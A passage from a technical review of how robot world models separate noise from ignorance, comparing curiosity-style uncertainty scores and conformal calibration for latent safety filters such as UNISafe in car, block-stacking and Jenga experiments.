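The first term is the reconstruction error. Without the second term, the generator could copy the outcome into $z$, and the reconstruction would be perfect even if the model had learned nothing. A copied image of the tower would reveal where the tower stood before the pull, so $z$ would depend on $x$ and the second term would be positive. That term is zero when $z$ contains only what the state and action could not have predicted. A third network, the critic, estimates it by learning to match each $z$ to the transition it came from. With finite batches, the estimate is a lower bound on the term.

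Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\lambda$, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the real and the learned dynamics. If the networks can represent the real dynamics and training finds the best parameters, the reward is zero for every transition the agent visits.

They added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts learned encodings of future images, and tested it in a maze with four moving obstacles. Without noise, both versions got past all four. When the obstacles moved at random, the original agent rarely got beyond the first two, while the hindsight version explored the whole maze. In another test, the agent could fill its view with random pixels by standing still. The original agent did this endlessly. The noise also made RND perform much worse, but the hindsight version performed as well as it had without noise. These results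 come from three runs per setting.

Jarrett and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long exploration, with sticky actions and without the game score. The hindsight version found most of the rooms, while the original agent made no progress. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well.

The hindsight version also scored far more points in Bank Heist, a game in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze, but this is weak evidence of better exploration. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had already found that a curious agent can get stuck driving in and out of the maze because the banks reappear in unpredictable places. Banks sometimes reappear on top of the car, so the stuck agent earns many points while covering less of the maze. Their own method covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

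Hindsight has an advantage over subtraction for an alarm raised after the event. Once $z$ records that the block slipped, a well-trained reconstructor can predict the resulting image, so even a single slip should score low. Hindsight is harder to use for screening an imagined action, because the generator needs the real outcome as input. If it received the predicted outcome instead, the score would measure how well the networks reconstruct the model's own prediction, and an impossible jump to a safe spot could easily score low.

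Even after a real sideways push, the score may be misleading if the three networks are no longer being trained. None of them was trained on such a push, so the generator may put enough of the outcome into $z$ to reconstruct it well, and the critic may fail to detect this. The proof does not cover this case because it applies to transitions the agent visits during training.

### Rewarding the fall in error

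In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed one of the earliest remedies for the noisy TV, which is to reward the agent when its prediction error falls. The error on static stays high, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Hou and colleagues developed this idea into Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

LPM updates the model of the dynamics at regular intervals. A second network, the error model $g$, learns from a record of recent errors what error the dynamics model made before its latest update. It receives only the observation $o$ and the action $a$. After the agent sees the next observation $o'$, its reward is

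$$
r=g(o,a)-\ln\mathrm{MSE}\big(o',\,f(o,a)\big),
$$

where $f$ is the updated model and MSE is its squared error, averaged over pixels. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one, both as logarithms.

Suppose an update removes a systematic error $b$ and leaves noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the observation has many pixels, so that the random errors average out, the reward is roughly

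$$
\ln(b^2+\sigma^2)-\ln\sigma^2=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{b^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).
$$

This resembles the formula for information gain about a mean. The same improvement scores lower in a noisier place, where each observation also provides less information about the mean.

Hou and colleagues use the error model instead of directly comparing errors with a stored earlier version of the model, because a comparison with one earlier set of parameters can give a negative reward even when the new data were informative. Averaging over possible earlier parameters prevents this. They prove that the averaged reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and, under some conditions, is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a higher reward does not always mean a higher gain.

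On the digit task, LPM's rewards for both digits reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with 400 for the AMA. Hou and colleagues then tested agents in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states and averaged the results over ten runs. The LPM agent visited 1,434 states when the maze had a wall of random pixels and 1,340 when an idle action triggered random photographs, the highest coverage in both tests. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states visited slightly more states than LPM (1,276 compared with about 1,269).

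The Mountain Car test compared LPM with ensemble disagreement. Without noise, the ensemble was clearly better, covering 91.2 percent of the states to LPM's 76.5 percent. With noise, the ensemble's coverage fell to 61.0 percent and LPM's to 67.0 percent. The ensemble's larger drop fits the calculation that disagreement takes longer to fade where there is more noise. LPM's six-point lead with noise is less certain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 points.

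LPM fails both tests for use in a filter because its reward requires the real next observation and a model that keeps changing. Once the dynamics model stops training, the error model learns to predict its errors, and the average reward falls to zero wherever data are available, even if large systematic errors remain. If nobody recorded a sideways push, neither network has any past errors to learn from for that push.

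The error model can score an imagined action, since it does not need the outcome. But it predicts the total error, so a filter using it would again block pulls with harmless slips.

Learning progress also underestimates ignorance that fades slowly. If a model needs thousands of examples to learn how a tower falls, its error may hardly change from one update to the next, so the reward is about as low as it is for static. This matters less when engineers are still collecting data. They could use the reward to see which recordings improve the model and stop repeating pulls that no longer improve it.

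### Conditional information gain

Scores based on an ensemble do not have to wait for an outcome. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, apply one to imagined rollouts in DreamerV2, the second Dreamer agent. They start from a weakness of Plan2Explore, which scores every imagined step separately. If a rollout passes the same unfamiliar junction five times, Plan2Explore pays the full reward five times, although the first visit would provide much of the information. Their method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), therefore asks how much the whole rollout would teach the agent about the model parameters $w$:

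$$
\text{gain}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(w\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})-H(w\mid s_1,\dots,s_t)\Big].
$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the agent's belief about $w$, given the data collected so far and the listed states of the rollout. Each step is credited only with the information about $w$ that the data and earlier steps have not already provided.

No exact calculation is possible for deep networks, so Joseph and colleagues approximate it with five predictors, which they train in the same way as Plan2Explore's. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between member $k$'s prediction and the ensemble average at step $t$. The overlap between the disagreements at steps $j$ and $t$ is

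$$
C_{jt}=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\delta_k^{(j)}\cdot\delta_k^{(t)} .
$$

For $j=t$ this is the variance of the members' means, summed over the $d$ numbers in the latent. The reward is

$$
r_t=\ln\!\Big(C_{tt}+\hat\sigma^2 d-\mathbf c_t^{\top}\big(C_{<t}+\hat\sigma^2 d\,I\big)^{-1}\mathbf c_t\Big),
$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance, $C_{<t}$ contains the overlaps among the earlier steps, and $\mathbf c_t$ contains their overlaps with step $t$.

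Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 4 and $\hat\sigma^2d$ is 1. The reward for the first step is $\ln 5\approx1.61$. If the second step is unrelated to the first, the overlap is zero and its reward is also 1.61. If it repeats the first exactly, the overlap is 4 and its reward is $\ln(5-16/5)=\ln1.8\approx0.59$.

The method reduces each overlap to a single number because an ensemble of five can represent very little information. Identifying the correct member gives at most $\ln5$ nats, and with hundreds of latent dimensions, a single step may be enough to identify it. Later steps would then score close to zero. Single numbers avoid this but discard the direction of the disagreements, and the score is no longer a strict bound on the information gain.

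The predictors output no variance of their own, so Joseph and colleagues estimate the noise from the errors of the ensemble's average prediction $\bar\mu$ on $N$ training transitions:

$$
\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|s_{n+1}-\bar\mu(s_n,a_n)\big\|^2 .
$$

They use the average prediction because averaging partly cancels the members' individual errors. Some systematic error remains, so they regard $\hat\sigma^2$ as an upper bound on the real noise. The bound holds for new data, but on training data the networks may have partly memorised random outcomes, which would make the errors smaller than the noise.

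For a filter, it matters more that $\hat\sigma^2$ is one number for the whole latent space, so the television gets the same noise estimate as the corridor. Without the correction for repetition, the score is $\ln(C_{tt}+\hat\sigma^2d)$, which increases with $C_{tt}$. Once training ends and $\hat\sigma^2$ is fixed, this score ranks transitions in the same order as Plan2Explore's variance of the means. A filter could therefore make the same decisions using Plan2Explore's score with a different threshold.

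Joseph and colleagues tested CIG on twelve tasks, five of them with a television-like distraction that the agent could trigger, and ran each task five times. In the noisy grid worlds, five of the seven methods hardly ever reached the goal. Only CIG and Plan2Explore still succeeded, and CIG did better on every task. In a noise-free world with seven rooms, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. But in another noise-free maze, a method that seeks varied states succeeded about twice as often as CIG.

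These results support using an ensemble in noisy environments and, less directly, correcting for repetition. Plan2Explore covered less of a maze for a four-legged robot when the agent could trigger random changes in the wall colours, although Joseph and colleagues say that both ensemble methods are "immune to the distractor by construction". In their tests on the noise-free version of that maze, removing the single-number overlaps from the CIG reward made exploration stop early, and removing the correction for repetition slowed it. With that correction removed, also removing $\hat\sigma^2$ made no clear difference.

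CIG works before the outcome is known and with a frozen model, but its correction for repetition would be a mistake in a latent safety filter. If two imagined steps of a sideways push are unfamiliar in the same way, the values inside the logarithm are 5 and 1.8, so a threshold of 3 would flag the first step and pass the second. An exploring agent has less to learn from the second step, but that step is just as dangerous. A transition's score would also depend on how the rollout reached it, but the filter needs one value for each state and action.

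### One network that outputs both uncertainties

Evidential learning tries to get both uncertainties from a single network in one pass. For a continuous number, the network usually outputs four values $\gamma,\nu,\alpha,\beta$. They define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a distribution over the possible means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian forecast. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

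$$
\text{noise: }\ \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad
\text{ignorance: }\ \operatorname{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{(\alpha-1)\,\nu}.
$$

The ignorance is the noise divided by $\nu$, so $\nu$ plays the same role as the number of visits $n$ in $\sigma^2/n$.

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds evidential learning to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans inside a latent world model. The resulting method, MUARL, evaluates many action sequences and penalises both predicted safety violations and model uncertainty, adjusting the weights of the two penalties during planning. In a navigation task with a simulated car, the evidential estimate detected unfamiliar situations much better than an ensemble of stochastic models or a normalizing flow (a network that estimates how probable an input is under the training data). MUARL also kept safety violations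 lower than competing methods did on standard navigation tasks.

Of the five approaches, this one is closest to what a filter needs because it scores imagined actions, works with a frozen model and adds little computation. The main doubt is whether the network can learn a meaningful $\nu$, since no training example contains the correct value.

The usual loss for continuous numbers averages over all possible $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ and then scores the resulting forecast of the outcome. This forecast is a Student's t-distribution whose shape depends on $\alpha$ and whose width, for a given $\alpha$, depends only on $\beta(1+1/\nu)$. With $\alpha=2$, consider two possible outputs:

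| $\beta$ | $\nu$ | Noise | Ignorance | $\beta(1+1/\nu)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.98 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

Both give the same forecast and therefore the same loss, but the first estimate of ignorance is 50 times the second. The data don't determine which one the model learns, so that depends on how training happened to go unless a regulariser, an additional penalty in the loss, favours one of them.

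In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) study evidential methods for classification, regression and counts. They compare the estimated ignorance with a reference, roughly how much an ordinary model's forecast would vary if it learned from a new data set of the same size. They conclude that the methods do not represent this variation faithfully. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises their three main theorems. For the loss described above, the best solution is not unique. A second common loss scores each possible forecast separately and averages the scores. Without a regulariser, its best solution puts all the probability on one forecast, so the estimated ignorance is zero no matter how little data there is. With a regulariser, the solution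 differs from the reference at some penalty strengths.

The first result for the second loss occurs because an average of several losses can never be lower than the smallest of them. A network therefore reduces its loss by dropping every forecast except the best one. Only the regulariser keeps some spread, and the designer chooses its strength.

This criticism does not contradict MUARL's results. Jürgens and colleagues point out that recognising unfamiliar inputs requires only a relative measure, one that is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A filter also needs only the right ranking, because engineers can set its threshold on recorded data. But it must rank a quiet, untried push above a noisy, practised pull. The two rows of the table show that the loss alone does not guarantee this, since the network can trade its estimate of noise against its estimate of ignorance.

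For the untried push, a single network must also extrapolate $\nu$, as with the width of an RSSM's prior, whereas ensemble members can at least extrapolate differently from one another. A regulariser that lowers $\nu$ away from the training data could help an evidential network if its definition of "away" fits the task.

MUARL's safety results also call for caution, because penalizing uncertainty does not always make a planner safer. In *Learning from World Feedback*, penalties based on the dynamics model's uncertainty raised the collision rate from 26 to 34 percent. The experiments covered four types of world model, and the uncertainty estimates were misleading about safety. The two works used different systems, so this does not refute MUARL, but designers should test the penalty's effect on collisions directly rather than infer it from how well the score detects unfamiliar inputs.

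### Which scores can screen an imagined action?

A designer could make an outcome-based score available in advance by recording the AMA's or the hindsight agent's scores after many real transitions and training another network to predict them from the state and action alone. Averaging would remove most of the variation caused by individual slips, and the network could then score imagined actions. But there would be no recorded scores for a sideways push, so the network's predictions would be least reliable in the cases where the filter most depends on them.

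The table shows the number of networks used to compute each score. The figures for ensemble divergence come from Seo and colleagues, for their robot arm and simulated car.

| Method | Scores an imagined action before the outcome? | Works with a frozen model? | Networks required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise subtraction (AMA) | No | Yes, but only after the outcome | 1, with two outputs |
| Hindsight variable | No | Yes, but only after the outcome | 3 |
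| Learning progress (LPM) | No | No | 2 |
| Conditional information gain (CIG) | Yes | Yes, without the correction for repetition | 5 |
| Evidential learning (MUARL) | Yes | Yes, if the estimate of ignorance is reliable | 1 |
| Ensemble divergence (JRD) | Yes | Yes | 5 or 10 |

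## What changes when only ignorance counts as a hazard?

Seo and colleagues provide the most direct test with their filter, UNISafe, which treats a transition as a failure when ensemble members disagree too much about it. They ran the filter with several uncertainty scores, some of which respond to noise, and compared how often the robot failed and how often the filter stopped it from finishing its task.

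### From score to safety margin

UNISafe combines the failure classifier's score $\ell(z)$ for a latent state $z$ with the uncertainty $u$ of the transition that led to it:

$$
\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}.
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A state that looks safe still gets a negative margin if $u$ is above $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues then compute the safety value from this margin, using imagined rollouts of up to 20 steps for a simulated car and 30 for a robot arm. The value is therefore also negative in states from which every path leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar transition.

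At run time, the filter replaces a proposed action if its score is above $\epsilon$ or if the value of the predicted next state is too low. In an extended version, the robot halts and waits for a person if the fallback action is also too uncertain.

### Setting the threshold on familiar recordings

Nobody can tell in advance which score is too high, so Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction. This statistical method uses scores from held-out examples to find a limit that a new example's score will stay within, with a chosen probability. The held-out trajectories come from the same data collection as the training set, but neither the world model nor the ensemble trains on them.

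The method relies on ranks. Suppose there are $N$ held-out scores and one new score, and every ordering of the $N+1$ is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. The new score then has the same chance of being the smallest, the largest or anything between. If the threshold is the $k$-th smallest held-out score, with

$$
k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil ,
$$

the new score will be at or below it with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the distribution of scores looks like.

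Successive transitions in a recording are not exchangeable because each depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore rank whole trajectories. For each held-out trajectory they find the score that, say, 95 percent of its transitions do not exceed. They sort these trajectory scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold. With 100 trajectories and $\alpha=0.05$, that is the 96th. For a new trajectory from the same source,

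$$
P\big(\text{at least } 1-\alpha_{\text{trans}} \text{ of its transitions have } u\le\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}} .
$$

They set both $\alpha$ values to 0.05 for the car (500 held-out trajectories) and a simulated block task (100 trajectories), and to 0.10 for Jenga (30 trajectories). Using each trajectory's highest score would be stricter, but in practice a few badly estimated scores then raised the threshold so far that unfamiliar transitions passed.

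The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but less tightly than "95 percent" suggests. One trajectory in twenty may break the condition, with alarms on every transition, and the others may still have alarms on 5 percent of theirs. False alarms may therefore occur on almost 10 percent of familiar transitions, or 19 percent with the Jenga settings. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 30 calibration trajectories, the share of new trajectories that meet the condition averages 90 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

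None of this guarantees that the filter detects unfamiliar transitions, since the calibration set contains none. If a random number generator replaced the ensemble, the guarantee would still hold, but the filter would miss about 95 percent of dangerous pushes. Most alarms can also be false if unfamiliar transitions are rare enough. If one transition in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the filter flags all of those and 5 percent of familiar transitions, only about 2 percent of its alarms are correct. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only familiar data. But they also say that the filter can reliably classify a transition above the threshold as unfamiliar because familiar transitions rarely score so high, which doesn't account for the possibility that unfamiliar transitions are even rarer.

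The filter may also break the condition the guarantee depends on. Its fallback actions can take the robot to states missing from the recordings, and a trajectory with many interventions is then no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes this problem for its own filter, which uses the same trajectory-level calibration.

Conformal prediction can instead bound the more dangerous error, which is accepting a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a calibration that keeps the probability of this error below a chosen level. The calibration needs labelled failures, and the bound holds only for new failures that are exchangeable with them, so it would not cover failures caused by a sideways push that nobody has tried.

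### The simulated car

The car drives at constant speed and can turn left, turn right or go straight. In one test the forbidden regions were two strips along the edges of the map, and none of the 1,000 training trajectories entered them, so the filter had to infer the danger from uncertainty alone. Seo and colleagues know the car's exact equations, so they could calculate which states are safe and check the filter's classifications against the results.

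| Score | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRD | 93% | 95% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Variance of means | 89% | 97% | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Maximum predicted noise | 78% | 88% | 0.83 | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 98% | 88% | 0.93 | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 99% | 56% | 0.78 | 64.0% |

"Maximum predicted noise" is the largest spread that any ensemble member predicts. The density scores come from a normalizing flow trained on latent states, either alone or together with actions. The state-only density score did worst because it cannot detect the car's impossible jumps to a safe spot.

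The variance of means correctly classified slightly more of the unsafe states than the JRD did but misclassified more of the safe ones. The JRD had a larger lead in the driving test, where results depend on the fallback policy as well as on the filter's classifications.

Predicted noise had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5, so the members' forecasts were noticeably wider in the unrecorded strips. An entropy split would subtract this extra width as noise even though it comes from ignorance. The JRD still worked here, so the members must have disagreed enough to outweigh the extra width.

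The calibrated threshold also worked well. When Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3, the share of unsafe states that the JRD filter recognised fell from 95 to about 44 percent. When they lowered it by 0.3, the share of safe states recognised fell from 93 to 85 percent.

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 careful trajectories and a varying number of random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with an uncertainty-blind filter, which uses only the failure classifier. Without random trajectories, the blind filter's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500, both reached 0.97. Counting ignorance as a hazard helped most when data were scarce, and did not reduce accuracy once the data covered collisions.

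This second result depended on an exemption. The car could avoid the obstacle by driving off the map, which was safe but unfamiliar. UNISafe would have treated this as a failure, so Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and switched off the uncertainty penalty outside the map. A real robot does not have access to its true position. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object more generally that UNISafe can keep a robot out of new regions that are safe. A better measure of ignorance would not solve this problem, because the robot really is ignorant about those regions.

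### Plucking a block

The block task is harder and shows larger differences. A simulated arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories, including failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. A run counts as incomplete if time runs out before it succeeds or fails.

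| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Uncertainty-blind | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained only on successes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe with JRD | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe with maximum predicted noise | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
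| UNISafe with density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |

All four versions of UNISafe had fewer failures than the filters without an uncertainty threshold. The variance of means had the lowest failure rate, 0.18, but its two-percentage-point difference from the JRD is within the sampling error for 1,000 runs. The two differed clearly in unfinished tasks, with 28 percent for the variance of means and 8 percent for the JRD. Separating noise from ignorance therefore mainly reduced needless blocking, without making failures rarer.

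The JRD filter compares more favourably with the filter based on maximum predicted noise. The two replaced almost the same share of actions, but the JRD filter had five fewer failures and three fewer incomplete runs per hundred, so its interventions were better timed.

Seo and colleagues calibrated all these scores on the same familiar recordings, so each threshold should let through about the same share of familiar transitions. One score still blocks the task much more than another, probably because calibration controls how many false alarms occur but not when. The variance of means is higher where there is more noise, so its false alarms should cluster at the noisiest moments, such as when the gripper pulls on a block. Because the task cannot be completed without those moments, false alarms there would do more harm than the same number scattered over the arm's approach.

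The experiment does not test this explanation, and it varies more than the score. For the variance of means, Seo and colleagues trained different ensemble members, with a fixed variance as in Plan2Explore, so part of the difference could come from the training. Computing both scores from the same ensemble would settle this.

General pessimism was a poor substitute for an uncertainty score. Seo and colleagues adapted COMBO, which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data without measuring uncertainty. The adapted version replaced 55 percent of the actions, but the arm still failed in 41 percent of runs, the same rate as with no filter.

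A soft penalty also worked less well than a threshold. Seo and colleagues trained a task policy that was penalized for uncertainty, measured by the JRD, but could still accept uncertainty if the expected reward was high enough. This policy failed in 63 percent of runs. Adding UNISafe reduced failures to 26 percent, but left a third of the runs incomplete.

### More difficult blocks and a real Jenga tower

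Seo and colleagues also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks and tried a second task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe trajectories. In these harder conditions, UNISafe with the JRD cut the first policy's failures from 52 to 22 percent and the second's from 58 to 31 percent. The uncertainty-blind filter reduced the first policy's failures only to 49 percent and raised the second's to 62 percent. UNISafe again left more tasks unfinished, 14 percent with the first policy and 31 percent with the second, compared with 0 and 25 percent without a filter.

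In the hardware test, a person controlled a robot arm to pull a block from a Jenga tower. UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but intervened when the person tried something erratic. Seo and colleagues also replayed the recorded actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82 percent of replays with the uncertainty-blind filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe, even though they had given the blind filter a more cautious switching margin because its safety values were inflated. UNISafe replaced 19 percent of the actions, and the blind filter replaced 8 percent.

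This is strong evidence for treating unfamiliar transitions as hazards. Seo and colleagues tested only the JRD on the hardware, however, so the result doesn't show whether it works better than other scores. All 50 recordings were failures, so the replays could not show how often the filter would have spoiled a good attempt. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way each time.

Cao and Bansal found that needless blocking can be a serious problem even with the JRD. They retested UNISafe in a simulation in which an arm puts a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time step or giving it delayed images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the five systems compared, but its score kept crossing the threshold, so the safety policy repeatedly took over and the robot often stalled.

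Cao and Bansal suspect that members disagree more often in manipulation tasks because the images, actions and contacts are more varied than in the car example. Another possible cause is the effect calculated earlier, in which many tiny disagreements add up across a large latent. Many of the alarms may have been correct by UNISafe's rule, because the disturbed conditions were unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal note that the replayed actions in their hardware tests do not reveal this kind of stalling, and the same limitation applies to the Jenga replays.

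### No test with a known amount of noise

The argument for separating noise from ignorance depends on noisy environments, but none of the UNISafe experiments controls the noise. The car's current state and steering fully determine its next position and heading. Seo and colleagues mention the car's "limited aleatoric uncertainty" when they discuss the small gap between the scores. The appendix experiments vary the amount of data, the task policy and the properties of the blocks, but none adds noise of a known size to the transitions.

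The harder block task comes closest. A camera cannot show a block's weight or friction, so variation in them looks like noise to the world model if the training data include it, and like unfamiliar behaviour if they don't. Seo and colleagues did not compare uncertainty scores on this task, so its results don't help to choose between the scores.

A controlled test would be easy to design. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use a version of the car that sometimes steers the wrong way:

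$$
\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\Delta t\,\delta_t a_t,\qquad \delta_t\in\{-1,1\}.
$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the heading and $a_t$ the steering command. A random sign $\delta_t$, which the car cannot observe, sets whether it turns as commanded or the opposite way. Driving straight adds no noise because $a_t$ is zero, while a full turn changes the heading by about 0.06 radians in one direction or the other. Seo and Bajcsy built this car to study how a robot should act when outcomes are uncertain, but it could also be used to compare scores. An experimenter could record thousands of noisy turns in one part of the map and none in another. A good score would stay low for the recorded turns and rise for the unrecorded ones, and the experimenter could vary the probability of a wrong turn to see when each score begins to fail.

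### One threshold for quiet and noisy transitions

Noisy data can also raise the calibrated threshold enough to let unfamiliar transitions pass. Suppose 10 percent of familiar transitions are noisy and score 0.2, while the rest score 0.01. The 95 percent quantile then falls among the noisy transitions, so the threshold is 0.2. An unfamiliar push that scores 0.1 passes, although its score is ten times that of an ordinary familiar transition. The guarantee still holds, because the filter rarely raises a false alarm on familiar data.

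If only 4 percent of familiar transitions are noisy, the filter makes the opposite error. The quantile falls among the quiet transitions and the threshold drops to 0.01, so the filter catches the unfamiliar push but also blocks every noisy transition. UNISafe's trajectory-level calibration gives the same result. If a Jenga recording has 100 steps and the pull takes four, 95 percent of the steps score at most 0.01. The filter may then block all four steps of the pull in every trajectory without violating the guarantee, and the robot would never get the piece out.

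Real scores are spread out, so the change would be less abrupt, but the threshold would still depend on how common noisy transitions are in the recordings. If engineers add many noisy but harmless pulls to the calibration set, the filter can become more permissive everywhere, including for quiet pushes.

A score that removes the effect of noise reduces this problem. Suppose the members have in effect learned from 100 independent observations of every familiar transition, some with a noise standard deviation of 3 and the rest with 0.1. The variance of means is about 0.09 for the noisy transitions and 0.0001 for the quiet ones. If 10 percent of the transitions are noisy, the threshold on this variance will be near 0.09, and an untried push with a score of 0.05 passes. The JRD is about the same for both kinds, so the noisy transitions no longer raise the threshold. For the untried push, the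 JRD is close to its maximum if the members forecast little noise. In practice the JRD does not remove noise perfectly, particularly when a transition has several distinct outcomes or changes many parts of the latent at once, so a group of noisy transitions can still have higher scores.

### Thresholds that depend on the state

A single threshold is too strict in some places and too loose in others, so an obvious remedy is to let it vary. The JRD already does this in a way. For two members with the same predicted noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a small gap between their means, the earlier approximation gives

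$$
\mathrm{JRD}>\epsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Var}(\mu_k)>2\sigma^2\epsilon ,
$$

which is a threshold on the variance of the means that rises with the predicted noise. It works if the noise estimate is right, which nobody can count on for an unfamiliar action. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) deals with this by defining a "certain set" of states and actions. It assumes that, inside this set, no ensemble member underestimates the noise, and the filter makes its predictions there.

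Another way is to calibrate separately for different kinds of situation. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that moves over normal and slippery ground. The method uses part of the calibration data to train a decision tree that groups situations with similar prediction errors, based on the robot's speed, its action and what its camera shows. It then uses the rest of the data to set a conformal threshold for each group. The aim is a region around each prediction that contains the robot's next state at least 90 percent of the time.

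With a single threshold for all situations, the region contained the next state nearly 100 percent of the time on normal ground, but only 62 to 72 percent of the time on slippery ground. On normal ground it was also 40 to 53 times larger than necessary. With separate thresholds, the region contained the next state about 91 percent of the time on normal ground and 91 to 94 percent on slippery ground. Marques and Berenson needed no data from the test map to set the separate thresholds, only data from maps that looked similar.

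The experiment calibrated the total prediction error, which includes both noise and ignorance, so it does not directly show how well local thresholds would work for UNISafe. In the earlier example, the threshold would be 0.2 for the noisy pulls and 0.01 for the quiet movements, so a push with a score of 0.1 would pass or fail depending on its group. A decision tree assigns every input to some group, including inputs unlike anything in the data. If the tree groups a sideways push with straight pulls because the gripper touches the same block, the push gets the lenient threshold meant for pulls.

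Local thresholds also need more data. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that no finite calibration set can give a useful guarantee for each individual input, so they settle for a guarantee for each group. They had at least 176,000 recorded transitions. Conformal prediction needs at least nine trajectories per group for a 90 percent guarantee, so UNISafe's 30 Jenga trajectories would cover at most three groups. The threshold also cannot depend on anything the encoder discards. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* explains that a safe and an unsafe state may have the same latent, in which case the filter must treat them alike.

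A filter can instead adjust its caution while the robot operates. The method of Huriot and colleagues, ACoFi, leaves uncertainty out of training and varies the safety value that an action must reach. After each step it compares the predicted safety value with an updated estimate based on the new observation. It keeps a margin for such errors and updates a number $\alpha_t$, which controls the size of the margin:

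$$
\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).
$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer accepts, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error above the margin lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next margin. In the long run the share of such errors approaches $\alpha$, even if the data are not exchangeable. But the guarantee applies to the learned safety values, not to actual accidents, and the margin widens only after an error has exceeded it. If that first error leads to a sideways push that topples the tower, the robot may not survive.

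Cao and Bansal use the same updating rule with a different error, the distance between the predicted latent and the one inferred from the next image. This distance reflects both noise and ignorance. In one of their hardware tests, a robot carried a tomato in a dustpan, and the error rose sharply mid-run because the tomato was bouncing. A filter that adapts to such errors becomes more cautious after a random bounce, even if the world model has nothing left to learn about such bounces.

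## When does low disagreement hide ignorance?

The JRD measures how far an ensemble's members disagree relative to the noise they predict, so it works only if those noise estimates reflect only environment noise. A member that predicts an outcome badly can lower its training loss by raising its predicted variance instead of correcting its mean. The larger variance then lowers the JRD for a transition that the ensemble has not learned.

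### Errors that members count as noise

Suppose the outcome of a push has mean $m$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The members' average squared error is then

$$
\frac1K\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu_k)^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar\mu-m)^2}_{\text{shared error}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .
$$

Each member's loss is lowest when its predicted variance equals its average squared error. So where the members fit the data poorly, the noise estimate includes all three terms.

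The table shows two members that predict means 2 apart for a push whose real noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, both members predict the same variance.

| What the predicted variance contains | Predicted variance | JRD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| Noise and disagreement | 1.25 | 0.322 |
| Noise, disagreement and a shared error of 4 | 17.25 | 0.029 |

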